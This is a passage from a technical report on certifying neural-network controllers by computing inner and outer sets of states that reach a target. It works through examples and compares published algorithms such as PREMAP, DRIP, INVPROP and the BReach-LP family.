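In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) looked for a better rule by running their version of the algorithm, PREMAP2, with random mixtures of ten scores and measuring how fast the coverage improved. Scores based on looseness did best, especially those that weight a neuron's error by its coefficient in the final bound, much as the gap identity in *BernBRS* does. The even-split score was associated with slower improvement.

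PREMAP draws one batch of samples at the start, and every split divides it. After ten even splits, a batch of 2,000 has about two samples left per piece, far too few to estimate a volume or tune a slope. PREMAP2 draws new samples when a piece has too few, and it can compute confidence intervals for the volumes. With 2,000 samples, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide on most tasks.

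The algorithm uses sampling to decide when to stop, so "75% coverage" is an estimate, but the guarantee for each state in the union is certain. If the volume has to be certain too, the 2023 version computes it exactly once the estimate passes the threshold. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a δ that the user picks. That may be enough for studying a network's behaviour, but not for an engineer who wants certainty before switching on a machine.

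### Results on controllers

On small networks, one can instead compute the exact preimage by going through the regions where the network is affine. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with PREMAP on a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons that assigns positions to four parking lots. For the first lot, the exact method took 3,111 seconds and returned ten polytopes, while PREMAP took 1.1 seconds and covered 96% of the preimage with four polytopes.

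They also tested three larger controllers. One balances a pole on a cart, one lands a spacecraft on the moon, and one steers an aircraft into formation behind a leader (the "Dubins rejoin" task). The cart-pole controller has four inputs and the others have eight. The aim was 75% coverage within 1,000 rounds, with cuts along the coordinates. For the widest box in each paper, the results were:

| Controller | Hidden layers | 2023 algorithm | PREMAP |
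|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2 × 64 | 32 polytopes, 77%, 27 s | 66 polytopes, 76%, 31 s |
| Lunar lander | 2 × 64 | 159 polytopes, 75%, 135 s | 97 polytopes, 75%, 76 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 2 × 256 | 1,002 polytopes, 58%, 1,267 s | 677 polytopes, 75%, 590 s |

PREMAP is clearly better on the hardest task, where the earlier algorithm used up its allowed rounds. On the cart-pole, PREMAP needed twice as many polytopes as the earlier algorithm, which doesn't fit the average savings reported for its new scoring rule. The two papers' settings may differ in other ways, so I would not conclude much from any single row.

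More importantly, these experiments don't compute backprojection sets. The "target" is an action, such as pushing the cart to the left, and the result is a set of states in which the network is certain to choose that action. The computation doesn't involve the system's dynamics. A feedback loop adds the term in Ax to each condition, which takes very little extra computation but changes which states satisfy the conditions. The figures show that the search can handle controllers of this size, but not what coverage to expect for a target in the state space.

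Björklund and colleagues ran PREMAP and PREMAP2 on the same tasks with neuron splitting only, ten random seeds and a limit of ten minutes:

| Controller | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 27% after 600 s | 78% after 21 s |
| Lunar lander | 49% after 600 s | 75% after 30 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 0% after 600 s | 47% after 596 s |

This is a large improvement, but the comparison somewhat overstates it by excluding coordinate cuts, which usually give PREMAP better results on these tasks. On the same Dubins rejoin box where PREMAP2 stopped at 47%, PREMAP had reached 75% in 183 seconds by cutting coordinates, though probably on a different machine.

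Zhang and colleagues compared the two ways of splitting on narrower boxes. To reach 75%, the cart-pole needed 3 polytopes with coordinate cuts and 106 with neuron splits, and the Dubins rejoin task needed 2 and 226. They explain that one cut through the box can make many neurons stable at once, while a neuron split is sure to stabilize only one. The lunar lander also needed fewer polytopes with coordinate cuts (36 against 134), but took 35 seconds instead of 14, because trying every coordinate takes time. For a controller with only a few state variables, cutting coordinates is the sensible default.

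### How the cost grows with dimension

Halving every coordinate of a d-dimensional box produces 2ᵈ cells, which is 4 for the cart, 64 for a quadrotor with six state variables and about 2 × 10⁸¹ for a system with 270. With 16 intervals per coordinate, a grid has 256 cells in two dimensions but almost 17 million in six. Even at one millisecond per cell, the six-dimensional grid would take more than four and a half hours for one time step.

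Choosing the cuts one at a time postpones this growth. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of polytopes grew roughly in proportion to the size of the box. For the Dubins rejoin controller, tripling the box's width in only one of its eight coordinates raised the number from 211 to 677. If each of the other coordinates behaved the same way, tripling all eight widths would multiply the number by about 11,000. The number also rose with the coverage level, about linearly for the cart-pole but sharply for Dubins rejoin as the level approached 100%.

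Splitting on neurons produces up to 2ⁿ pieces for n unstable neurons, regardless of the number of state variables. This suits image classifiers, which have hundreds of inputs, and can also suit very small controllers. The double-integrator network of Everett and colleagues has ten hidden neurons, or twelve with the clipping layers, so splitting on all of them gives at most 4,096 pieces, and the bounds are exact in each. Splitting on all 128 hidden neurons of the cart-pole controller is infeasible unless most are already stable over the box.

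## Using the target to narrow the box

We compute the backreachable box without using the network, so it can contain many states from which the network never reaches the target. CROWN's bounds over this box rule out some of these states, because no control between the bounds would bring them to the target. We can remove those states and bound the network again over what remains.

### The refinement loop

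Everett and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DRIP, short for Domain Refinement Iteration with Polytopes. They built it for outer sets, to certify that a robot avoids an obstacle. For one time step, it works as follows:

1. Compute the backreachable box and take it as the first outer set.
2. Bound the network over the current outer set.
3. Remove the states that these bounds rule out. The remaining states form the new outer set.
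4. Go back to step 2.

Step 3 uses the facet-by-facet outer set described earlier, so it needs no solver. For a target {x : Hx ≤ h} and next state x′, CROWN gives a matrix M and a vector n with

Mx + n ≤ Hx′ for every x in the current outer set.

If x leads to the target, then Hx′ ≤ h, so x must satisfy Mx ≤ h − n. The new outer set adds these inequalities to the old ones, so it lies inside the old set and still contains the whole backprojection set.

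In the one-dimensional example with λ = 0, the first round gives the same outer set as before, [−0.5, 7/6]. The next two rounds lower the right end to 1.038 and then 1.009. Each round divides the distance to the true value of 1 by about four, but the distance never reaches zero.

Everett and colleagues suggest stopping after a fixed number of rounds, or once a round removes too little volume. Akinwande and colleagues extend the loop to nonlinear systems and call the result DRIPy. They stop after ten rounds, or once the old volume exceeds the new one by less than 1%.

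### From a smaller box to a larger inner set

Any relaxation box gives a sound inner set, so narrowing the box could do harm only by cutting off states that reach the target. An outer set contains all of these states, so a box that encloses the outer set cuts off none of them. For the same reason, Akinwande and colleagues search for inner sets only inside an outer set.

We now take [−0.5, 7/6] as the relaxation box and compute an inner set with λ = 1. The chord is 0.7x + 0.35, so the bounds on the control are

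−0.35x − 0.175 ≤ π(x) ≤ −0.5x.

The left end of the target requires 0.65x − 0.175 ≥ −0.5, or x ≥ −0.5. The right end requires 0.5x ≤ 0.5, or x ≤ 1. The inner set is therefore [−0.5, 1], which equals the exact backprojection set.

The same two calculations recover the small target that first gave an empty set:

| Target | Backreachable box | Inner set over that box | Outer set (λ = 0) | Inner set over the outer set |
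|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.167, 1] | [−0.5, 1.167] | [−0.5, 1] |
| [−0.05, 0.05] | [−1.05, 1.05] | Empty | [−0.05, 0.417] | [−0.05, 0.1] |

Both inner sets in the last column are exact, although both outer sets are still too long on the right. The chord determines the left end of the inner set and is exact at the ends of the box, so it loses no states on the left once the box and the backprojection set have the same left end. An engineer who wants an inner set can therefore stop narrowing the box as soon as the inner set stops growing, even if the outer set is still shrinking.

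The result depends on using different slopes in the outer and inner passes. With λ = 1 in both, the first outer set is [−1, 7/6]. Later rounds bring the right end toward 1 but never move the left end from −1. The inner set over [−1, 1] is then only [−1/3, 1]. CROWN's area rule would choose λ = 1 in every round here. It is safer to compute an outer set for each slope and keep the states that lie in both, since the intersection of two outer sets is still an outer set.

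### When the box doesn't shrink

For the cart, the loop can stall in the first round. Over the backreachable box [−5, 5] × [−3.5, 3.5] with λ = 0, the outer test gives four inequalities:

- −0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ ≤ 5.75 and 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ ≥ −5.75 from the velocity facets,
- 0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂ ≤ 4.625 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ −3.7 from the position facets.

The linear constraints cut off the corners of the box, but the remaining polytope still touches all four sides. The smallest box around it is the one we started with, so another round of narrowing would change nothing.

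DRIP avoids this by bounding the network over the polytope itself. Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. DRIP adds a linear layer in front of the system to turn these weights into a state, and computes the neuron ranges over the weights. The smallest value of a linear function over the weights is its smallest coefficient, so finding the ranges doesn't require solving an LP. The backward pass for the final bounds stops before reaching the added layer, so those bounds are still functions of the state.

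For the cart, this narrows the first neuron's input, x₁ + x₂, from [−8.5, 8.5] to [−3.7, 5.7], which lowers the chord's height above the ReLU at zero from 4.25 to 2.24. The second neuron's input, x₁ − x₂, narrows much less, to [−7.17, 8.5]. With λ = 0, the inner set over this polytope is still empty, so one round is not enough here.

However, DRIP has to list the polytope's corners, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Each round also adds one inequality per facet of the target, which makes 24 for the cart after five rounds. A variant, DRIP-HPoly, uses LPs to find a box around the polytope instead of listing the corners. It is more practical in high dimensions, but it can stall as described above.

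Using several slopes can also let a stalled box-based loop shrink the box again. With λ = 1, the upper velocity facet gives 0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ ≤ 5.75. Adding this to the λ = 0 inequality cancels x₁ and lowers the upper bound on x₂ from 3.5 to 2.875.

A program doesn't always need LPs to find the new box. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, give a formula for a single inequality a·x ≤ b. If aᵢ is positive, the new upper limit on xᵢ is

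(b − Σⱼ≠ᵢ min aⱼxⱼ)/aᵢ,

where each minimum is over the current box. If aᵢ is negative, the same expression gives a lower limit. For the λ = 1 inequality above, x₁ is at least −5, so the formula gives x₂ ≤ 3.3. That is weaker than 2.875 because it treats one inequality at a time.

After shrinking the box, their program evaluates the stored affine bounds over the smaller box instead of repeating the backward passes for the hidden layers. This took 0.3 seconds instead of 10 on a network with over 6,000 hidden neurons. A slower version, "complete clipping", uses the inequalities to tighten each neuron's range directly. Both versions were built for ordinary verification, where the program removes the part of the box that it has already verified. On one benchmark, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96%. On a stability problem for a two-dimensional quadrotor, α,β-CROWN did not finish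 in three days without clipping. It finished in 58 hours with the box formula and in 22 with complete clipping.

### How much the loop gained in tests

Everett and colleagues tested DRIP on the double integrator, using a controller with two five-neuron layers and going back five time steps. They measured error as the area by which the outer set exceeded the true set, divided by the true set's area. At the fifth step, DRIP's error was 371 times smaller than that of the earlier method of Rober, Everett and How, which uses boxes and no refinement. Both methods ran without splitting and took about 0.3 seconds.

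They also added the changes one at a time. Refining the boxes helped, but more than five rounds brought no further improvement. Polytopes built from the target's facets made the first three sets nearly perfect, and bounding the network over polytopes tightened the last two. Replacing many LPs with the formulas also saved time.

The factor of 371 is for outer sets after five steps, by which time the older method's errors had built up, so we can't use it to predict the result for a one-step inner set.

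The paper's other test uses a single step. A ground robot, steered by a network with two ten-neuron layers, must avoid an obstacle. Everett and colleagues split the obstacle into four cells and ran 15 rounds for each. Splitting the target this way loses no states from an outer set. The resulting set of states that might enter the obstacle in one step lay entirely inside the obstacle. A robot that starts outside the obstacle can therefore never hit it, so the analysis needs no further steps.

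### Using the target inside the network

DRIP uses the target to restrict the states, but then computes the neuron ranges from those states alone. INVPROP, the algorithm in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023), uses the target to compute the neuron ranges as well.

Their toy network shows how much this can help. It takes an input x between −2 and 2 and computes max(0, x) + max(0, x + 1), and we want the inputs for which the output is between 1 and 1.02. The input box alone limits the first neuron's input to [−2, 2], and the output range alone limits it to at most 1.02. A negative x gives an output below 1 and a nonnegative x gives 2x + 1, so the first neuron's input is in [0, 0.01] for every x that reaches the target.

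INVPROP finds such ranges with a multiplier γ ≥ 0. Suppose we want the smallest value of some quantity q(x), such as a neuron's input, among the states that reach the target. For those states, Hx′ − h is at most zero, so

q(x) ≥ q(x) + γ·(Hx′ − h).

CROWN can bound the right side from below over the whole box. This gives a valid lower bound on q for every state that reaches the target, whatever γ we choose. INVPROP tunes γ and the lower slopes by gradient ascent. Setting γ = 0 removes the target from the bound and recovers the usual method.

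In the one-dimensional example, take q(x) = x and the left end of the target, which requires x′ ≥ −0.5. The right side is x + γ(−0.5 − x′). The next state is at most x, so with γ = 1 the right side is at least −0.5, and so x ≥ −0.5. The right end of the target, with γ = 4/3, gives x ≤ 7/6. These two bounds give the same interval that DRIP found, as expected when the only neuron reads the state directly.

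In a deeper network, each neuron's range now depends on the layers after it as well as those before it, so INVPROP goes through the layers repeatedly until the bounds stop improving. On the tenth step back for the double integrator, repeating the passes shrank the ranges in the second hidden layer by about two orders of magnitude and the outer set by about four.

Kotha and colleagues compared INVPROP with ReBreach-LP, another of Rober and colleagues' methods:

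| System | Measure | ReBreach-LP | INVPROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, ten steps | Outer volume ÷ true volume | 4,021 (43 s) | 1.46 (18 s) |
| Quadrotor, one step | Volume of the outer box in position | 0.064 (662 s) | 0.0000249 (214 s) |

ReBreach-LP split its sets in both tests, using 15,625 pieces for the quadrotor, while INVPROP used no splitting. The quadrotor figures work out to a factor of about 2,570, although the paper's text says 257. The comparison leaves out DRIP because its implementation became numerically unstable over ten steps, but the paper reports that INVPROP also did better than DRIP in preliminary experiments.

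The main drawback is that the time needed to tighten every layer grows with the square of the number of layers. On an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, tightening only the last two hidden layers still let α,β-CROWN verify 54 of 116 hard cases instead of 48.

### Bounds that hold only for successful states

INVPROP computes its ranges by assuming that the state reaches the target. This is sound for an outer set, which only has to contain the states that do reach it. But we have to prove that every state in an inner set reaches the target, so using these ranges in the proof would be circular.

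The error can make a failing state look certain to succeed. For example, the policy u = max(0, −x) with next state x + u moves every negative state to 0 and leaves positive states unchanged. If the target is [−0.5, 0] and the relaxation box is [−1, 1], the states in the box that succeed are those in [−1, 0].

The control is never negative, so x ≤ x′. A state that reaches the target has x′ ≤ 0 and therefore x ≤ 0. INVPROP can use this to narrow the range of the neuron's input, −x, from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. With this range the neuron looks stable, both bounds on the control become −x, and the predicted next state is 0 everywhere. Every state in the box now passes the "every control" test, including x = 1, from which the system never moves.

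The correct procedure is to shrink the box to [−1, 0] and bound the network again. The bounds are the same, but the box condition x ≤ 0 is now one of the polytope's constraints, and the inner set is [−1, 0].

No such box condition guarantees the range of a hidden neuron in a deeper layer. The safe rule is to keep INVPROP's limits on the state, discard its ranges for the hidden neurons, and run ordinary CROWN over the final box. α,β-CROWN now includes INVPROP, so one program can produce both kinds of range, and the engineer has to make sure that the certifying pass doesn't use the target.

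The other methods in this section need a similar check. If DRIP bounds the network over a polytope, the inner set must include that polytope's inequalities. The box formula of Zhou and colleagues is safe as long as the stored bounds hold throughout the old box, because they then hold throughout the smaller one. Complete clipping gives ranges that hold only where its linear inequalities do, so the inner set must include those inequalities too. If the inequalities come from an outer set, adding them removes no successful states.

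*PREMAP* points out that INVPROP "cannot be directly extended" to inner sets, but the paper uses a sound workaround. For each facet of the target, it computes an outer set of the states that end up on the wrong side of that facet, then removes all of these sets. The remaining states must reach the target. INVPROP can assume that a state fails when computing each outer set, because the set describes failing states.

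In the one-dimensional example with the box [−1.5, 1.5], the states that miss the target on the left have x′ ≤ −0.5. The first bounds show that these states satisfy x ≤ −1/6. The neuron is inactive for all such states, so x′ = x and therefore x ≤ −0.5. On the right, λ = 1 gives x ≥ 1. Removing both regions leaves the exact set apart from its endpoints. In higher dimensions, the result is a box with polytopes removed, so it may not be convex, and it is harder to use as a target for an earlier time step.

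Zhang and colleagues later compared PREMAP with an updated INVPROP that can also compute inner sets. As before, these are sets of states in which the network chooses a given action:

| Controller | INVPROP | PREMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 81 polytopes, 76.0%, 20 s | 25 polytopes, 76.6%, 13 s |
| Lunar lander | 256 polytopes, 75.6%, 325 s | 12 polytopes, 75.9%, 8 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 295 polytopes, 44.1%, 361 s | 20 polytopes, 76.5%, 13 s |

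Zhang and colleagues attribute PREMAP's lead to how it chooses which piece to split and where. PREMAP and INVPROP also split differently, so the comparison doesn't show that tightening with the target is useless. They suggest combining PREMAP's splitting with INVPROP's tightening in future work.

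## Going back several time steps

The polytopes so far contain states that reach the target in exactly one step, but a cart may start five steps away. Everett and colleagues define the sets for longer horizons by recursion. P₀ is the target T, and

Pₖ = { x : Ax + Bπ(x) + c lies in Pₖ₋₁ }.

An inner set for k − 1 steps can replace Pₖ₋₁ as the target when computing an inner set for k steps. If the next state lies in it, the system is certain to be in the original target k − 1 steps later.

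The 2021 algorithm of Everett and colleagues includes this loop, but their experiments show only one-step sets, so they don't reveal a problem that arises at the second step. The formula requires the target to be a box with corners x′_min and x′_max. The original target is a box, but the first step produces a polytope, or a union of up to 256 polytopes if the program uses a 16 × 16 grid. The algorithm passes this union to the next step and still uses two corner vectors, but does not specify how to compute them. The programmer has to choose a method, and the obvious one is wrong.

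### The bounding box is not a valid target

The smallest box around the inner set, the obvious choice, can include states that miss the target at the next step. For the cart, the inner set was the triangle with corners (1, 0), (−1, 2/3) and (−1, −2/3), so the box is [−1, 1] × [−2/3, 2/3]. At the box's corner (1, 2/3), the network outputs 4/3 and the next velocity is 2, which is above the target's limit of 1.5.

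The mistake produces false guarantees about real starting states. From (5/9, 2/9), the network outputs 4/9 and moves the cart to (1, 2/3), which is inside the bounding box, but one step later the cart misses the target. If we split the relaxation box on both neurons, so that the bounds are exact, the calculation wrongly includes (5/9, 2/9) among the states that reach the target in two steps.

The multi-step algorithm that Rober and colleagues published for obstacles starts every round by putting a rectangle around the previous set. This is correct for outer sets, because enlarging an obstacle is safe. It is an easy mistake to do the same with a goal, which cannot safely be enlarged. Taking the convex hull of a union of polytopes can fail for the same reason, since the exact one-step set need not be convex.

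### Using the polytope itself

The general formula from earlier accepts any polytope {x : Hx ≤ h} as a target, so we can keep the triangle and use its own facets. Its conditions are x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ ≤ 1. The entries of HB are 3.5, −2.5 and −0.5, so the first facet takes the upper bound on the control and the other two take the lower bound. Over the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] with λ = 0, this gives

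- 2.75x₁ + 5.75x₂ ≤ −2.5,
- 2.25x₁ − 3.25x₂ ≤ −1.5,
- −0.75x₁ − 1.25x₂ ≤ 0.5.

No state satisfies all three inequalities, because adding 0.24 times the first and 0.04 times the second to the third gives 0 ≤ −0.16. The relaxation gap is the same as for the first step, but the target's area has shrunk from 15 to 1.33, so a relaxation box that was narrow enough for one step can be too wide for two. When the box is split on both neurons, the calculation returns every state in it that the network moves into the triangle. These states cover an area of about 0.81.

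The number of inequalities per polytope grows slowly. If the target has m facets and the state has n coordinates, the new polytope has at most m + 2n inequalities, so for the cart the count goes from 4 to 8 to 12. The number of polytopes can grow much faster, because each cell of the relaxation box can produce one polytope for every polytope in the target. With 256 cells per step, there could be 256 polytopes after one step, 65,536 after two and almost 17 million after three.

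Treating the polytopes as separate targets also loses states, just as cutting the original target did. Suppose that, in the one-dimensional example, splitting gives the exact one-step set as two intervals, [−0.5, 0] and [0, 1]. With λ = 1 and no further splitting, the second step returns [−0.25, 0] for the first interval and [0.5, 2] for the second. If we merge the intervals into [−0.5, 1] first, it returns [−0.1, 2], which includes the missing states between 0 and 0.5. It therefore makes sense to merge neighbouring polytopes whenever their union is convex.

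### Shrinking to a box

A box that lies entirely inside the polytope is also a valid target, and it keeps the published formula usable. A box with corners p and q lies inside {x : Mx ≤ m} exactly when

M⁺q + M⁻p ≤ m,

which is a linear condition on p and q. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of the side lengths under this condition gives the box of largest volume, and the problem is convex. For the triangle the answer is [−1, 0] × [−1/3, 1/3].

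This box has half the triangle's area. When it is used as the target and the relaxation box is again split on both neurons, the second-step set has area 0.54 instead of 0.81. In higher dimensions the loss can be far larger. If an n-dimensional polytope is a corner cut off a box by one slanted plane, the largest box inside it fills n!/nⁿ of its volume, which is half in two dimensions, 22% in three and 1.5% in six. The program may incur this loss again at every step.

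Akinwande and colleagues use boxes in this way for nonlinear systems. They find a box inside an outer set, certify it, and make it the target for the step before. They compare three ways of fitting the box. On a benchmark cart, five steps back, fitting a box among sampled states that succeed gave sets between 5 and 21 times larger than shrinking the outer set toward its centre. Finding the largest box that contains no sampled failures gave the smallest sets of the three. For simplicity, both methods that use samples maximise the sum of the side lengths instead of the volume. I'd be careful with that shortcut, because in the triangle it would pick the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no area.

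### How the losses add up

The exact two-step set in the one-dimensional example is [−0.5, 2]. The next table shows the sets the method finds when each step is "unrefined" or "refined". An "unrefined" step uses λ = 1 over the whole backreachable box. A "refined" step first narrows that box with an outer set, as in the previous section.

| First step | Second step | Two-step inner set | Share of the exact set |
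|---|---|---|---|
| Unrefined, [−0.167, 1] | Unrefined | [0.295, 2] | 68% |
| Exact, [−0.5, 1] | Unrefined | [−0.1, 2] | 84% |
| Unrefined, [−0.167, 1] | Refined | [−0.167, 2] | 87% |
| Refined, [−0.5, 1] | Refined | [−0.5, 2] | 100% |

In the first row, the target for the second step is [−1/6, 1] and its backreachable box is [−7/6, 2]. The lower bound on the next state is (13x − 7)/19, which must be at least −1/6, so x ≥ 0.295. The resulting set no longer contains 0, although a system that starts at 0 stays there and so never leaves the target.

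The loss grows quickly. If we continue without refinement and only consider states up to 2, where the network respects its control limits, the left end of the computed set moves to 0.88 after three steps and 1.78 after four, and the set is empty after five. The exact set over the same range is still [−0.5, 2], because every state in it reaches the target and stays there.

Errors affect a resting state most, because if one set in the recursion leaves it out, all later sets do too. For other states, the dynamics can magnify an error. This controller halves positive states at each step, so going backward doubles distances. With λ = 0, the first inner set ends at 0.5 instead of 1. Even if the second step is exact, its set ends at 1 instead of 2.

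There is a cheap remedy if the controller keeps the system in the target once it has arrived. To test this, we compute an inner set with the target itself as the relaxation box. In the one-dimensional example with λ = 1, the bounds over [−0.5, 0.5] are tight enough that every state in the target passes. The system therefore can't leave the target, and a state that arrives early is still there later. This lets us take the union of the target, the one-step set and the two-step set:

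[−0.5, 0.5] ∪ [−0.167, 1] ∪ [0.295, 2] = [−0.5, 2].

Here, two unrefined steps and one extra pass give the whole exact two-step set. The cart's target fails this test because a cart at the target's edge with an outward velocity leaves it.

The union is also enough without the test if the engineer only needs the system to be in the target at *some* step up to the horizon, which is how Akinwande and colleagues define reaching a goal. Each round can then add the original target to the next target, whether or not the system stays there.

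### Bounding several steps at once

Everett and colleagues name the build-up of error over many steps as an open problem and suggest computing n-step sets at once instead of recursively. For inner sets, CROWN can already do this if we treat n steps of the loop as one long network that takes the starting state as input, contains the controller's layers n times, and outputs the state n steps later. We start from the facets of the original target and substitute backward through the whole network.

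In the one-dimensional example, let the starting states range over [−7/6, 2], the box from the first row of the table. After one step, the state lies between −7/6 and 1. If we use that range for the second copy of the neuron, with λ = 1, the state after two steps is at least (10/19)x − 21/38. Requiring this bound to be at least −0.5 gives x ≥ 0.1. The inner set is therefore [0.1, 2], which is larger than [0.295, 2] but still excludes the resting state.

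The improvement comes entirely from the narrower range of the second neuron. If we had computed the first inner set over [−7/6, 1] instead of [−1.5, 1.5], two separate steps would also have given 0.1. In general, once the neurons' lines are fixed, substituting back through two steps gives the same facet inequalities as using the polytope as a target with a backward pass for each facet. But substituting back through both steps removes the requirement that the intermediate state lie in a relaxation box chosen in advance, because the ranges now hold for every state the system can reach from the starting box.

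This approach avoids both the growing list of targets and the shrinking boxes. But five steps multiply the number of layers by five, and the work CROWN does grows with the square of that number, so it rises about 25-fold. The bounds also loosen with depth. For the small controllers in this report the computing time hardly matters, but the looseness still might. (A MILP can cover several steps too, with the network encoded exactly, at a much higher cost.)

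### The BReach-LP family

The most detailed published tests of multi-step backward analysis with CROWN's bounds are for outer sets. In the first of their 2022 papers, Rober and colleagues introduced BReach-LP, which repeats the one-step calculation and encloses each result in a box. Each box includes some states that don't belong, and the next calculation then also covers states that lead to those, a problem called the wrapping effect.

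The second algorithm, ReBReach-LP, runs BReach-LP and then recomputes the sets. On this second pass, it bounds the network over each outer set instead of the larger backreachable box. It also adds constraints to the LPs, so that a state counts only if some sequence of controls takes it through all the later sets and into the target, with each control between the affine bounds for its step. On the double integrator, ReBReach-LP cut the error of the last set from 21.96 to 2.74 and raised the running time from 1.35 to 3.38 seconds.

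In the follow-up paper, Rober and colleagues merged the two into HyBReach-LP, which applies the later steps' constraints the first time it computes each set. They repeated the comparison on the same controller:

| Algorithm | Error of the last set | Time | Time with faster LP handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 24.5 | 1.54 s | 0.86 s |
| HyBReach-LP | 4.68 | 2.24 s | 0.84 s |
| ReBReach-LP | 2.97 | 3.41 s | 1.43 s |

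The faster handling includes skipping LPs that can't change the result. With it, HyBReach-LP takes no longer than the plain recursion and has less than a fifth of the error, so Rober and colleagues recommend it as the default. *BReach-LP*, Rober's 2023 MIT thesis, presents four variations of the method and proves that they are sound.

These errors understate how loose the boxes are, because they compare the area of each computed box with the area of the smallest box around the true set, not with the area of the true set itself. *BernBRS* makes a related criticism, that keeping one box per time step can be conservative. Even splitting into a 100 × 100 grid left some error, because a path can pass through every box in the sequence without passing through the true sets inside them.

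HyBReach-LP can save time by choosing which cells to split. It samples states that reach the target, draws a box around them, and then splits the cells furthest from that box. In a test with a six-dimensional quadrotor and an obstacle, a uniform grid needed 15,625 cells to prove safety. This took 1,365 seconds with the faster LP handling, and guided splitting cut this to 28 seconds.

### What carries over to inner sets

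The extra constraints cannot be used to compute an inner set, even though they account for much of the improvement. They require only that *some* sequence of controls reaches the target, while an inner set requires that every sequence does.

In the one-dimensional example, CROWN's bounds over [−1.5, 1.5] with λ = 1 allow next states from −0.975 to −0.4 at x = −0.8. Requiring the next state to lie in the target restricts the LP to the part from −0.5 to −0.4, so it detects no problem. But the network outputs 0 at −0.8, so the system stays there and never reaches the target.

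The outer sets are still useful, because we can bound the network over the outer set for each step and add that set's limits as constraints on the inner set for the same step. This is the multi-step version of the refinement that gave the exact result in the last row of the first table.

Guided splitting needs a different rule for an inner set, where it should split near sampled successes that the polytopes don't yet cover. For an outer box, there is no reason to split near successes, since the box has to contain them anyway.

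It may also be better not to go back so far. If the engineer has a set of starting states in mind, forward analysis can cover the first part of the horizon and backward analysis the rest. The controller is certain to succeed if every state that the forward analysis allows at the meeting point lies in the inner set there. Akinwande and colleagues tried this on three nonlinear benchmarks, using at most a quarter of the horizon for the backward part because backward steps cost more. These are the times for their medium-sized controllers:

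| System | Forward steps + backward steps | Forward analysis alone | Combined, for reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 10.1 s |
| Car | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 261 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 7,350 s |

The combination was more than four times faster for the car but slower for the other two. For inner sets, I think the better reason to use it is that it keeps the recursion short. In the one-dimensional example, the inner set covered 68% of the exact set after two unrefined steps and was empty after five.

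## Checking a computed set before relying on it

The procedure returns a list of polytopes. Before switching on the controller, an engineer needs to know whether they cover every state where the system may start, whether the guarantee still holds under noise, and whether the program computed the polytopes correctly.

### Covering all the starting states

If the inner set is a single polytope and the starting set is convex, checking the corners of the starting set is enough. Every other starting state is a weighted average of the corners, and a polytope that contains the corners contains all their weighted averages. In many dimensions, a starting box has too many corners to list, so it is better to use the earlier check, which maximises the left side of each inequality over the starting set. If the starting set is not a box, that check takes one LP per inequality.

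Checking that the corners of a starting set lie in a union of polytopes does not show that the whole starting set does, because the union may have gaps. Cutting the one-dimensional target in half gave the inner set [−0.25, 0] ∪ [0.43, 1]. If the system may start anywhere in [−0.2, 0.9], it may start at 0.2, which is outside the union even though both ends of the range are inside.

Sidrane and Tumova turn the question around and search for a starting state that lies outside every polytope. If there is none, the union covers the starting set. A state is outside a polytope when it violates at least one of the polytope's inequalities, and the search has to choose which one. That choice makes the problem a MILP. Let polytope j have the inequalities aᵢⱼ·x ≤ bᵢⱼ. An equivalent way to write the test is to look for a starting state x and variables δᵢⱼ, each 0 or 1, such that

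aᵢⱼ·x ≥ bᵢⱼ − K(1 − δᵢⱼ) for all i and j, and Σᵢ δᵢⱼ = 1 for every j.

The state must be on or beyond facet i of polytope j when δᵢⱼ is 1, and the large constant K switches this condition off when δᵢⱼ is 0. If K is too small, conditions that should be off still exclude some states, and the solver can miss an uncovered one, so it is best to compute K from the size of the starting set. In the example, the solver looks for an x in [−0.2, 0.9] that satisfies (x ≥ 0 or x ≤ −0.25) and (x ≤ 0.43 or x ≥ 1), and it can return 0.2.

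There is one binary variable per inequality. Sidrane and Tumova tested the method on a robot moving in a plane, with up to 25 boxes for each of seven time steps, which makes up to 700 binary variables. Each check took less than 0.1 seconds, compared with several minutes for computing the boxes. One of their two starting sets passed with 15 or 25 boxes per step but not with 5. The controller was the same in all three runs, so a failed check can mean only that the inner set is too sparse. The same is true of the state 0.2 in the example above, which the network does bring to the target.

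Sidrane and Tumova use ≥ in their conditions, so a state exactly on a facet counts as outside. They accept this because it only makes the test stricter. But the test can fail when it shouldn't for polytopes that come from splitting a box, because neighbouring cells share a boundary. For the union [−0.5, 0] ∪ [0, 1], the solver can return x = 0, which counts as outside both intervals because it satisfies x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. The test then fails although the union has no gap.

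A slight overlap between the cells solves this. If the relaxation boxes are [−1.5, 0.01] and [−0.01, 1.5], with λ = 0 in the first and λ = 1 in the second, the inner sets are [−0.497, 0.01] and [−0.01, 1]. The overlap shrinks the result by 0.003 at the left end, and the starting set [−0.2, 0.9] now passes.

For a plain grid with one polytope per cell, we can cut the starting box along the grid walls and check each piece against its cell's polytope, without a MILP. The MILP is useful when the union combines different slopes, time steps or overlapping boxes.

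### Noise in the motion and in the sensors

The backward analysis of Everett and colleagues assumes no noise, but the two kinds of noise in their forward analysis can be added to it. Process noise ω changes the next state to Ax + Bu + c + ω. Sensor noise ν changes the network's input, so the control becomes π(x + ν). Both kinds must have known limits, because the guarantee has to cover the worst case, but neither has to follow a particular distribution.

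For process noise, we move each facet of the target inward by the most that the noise can push the next state across it:

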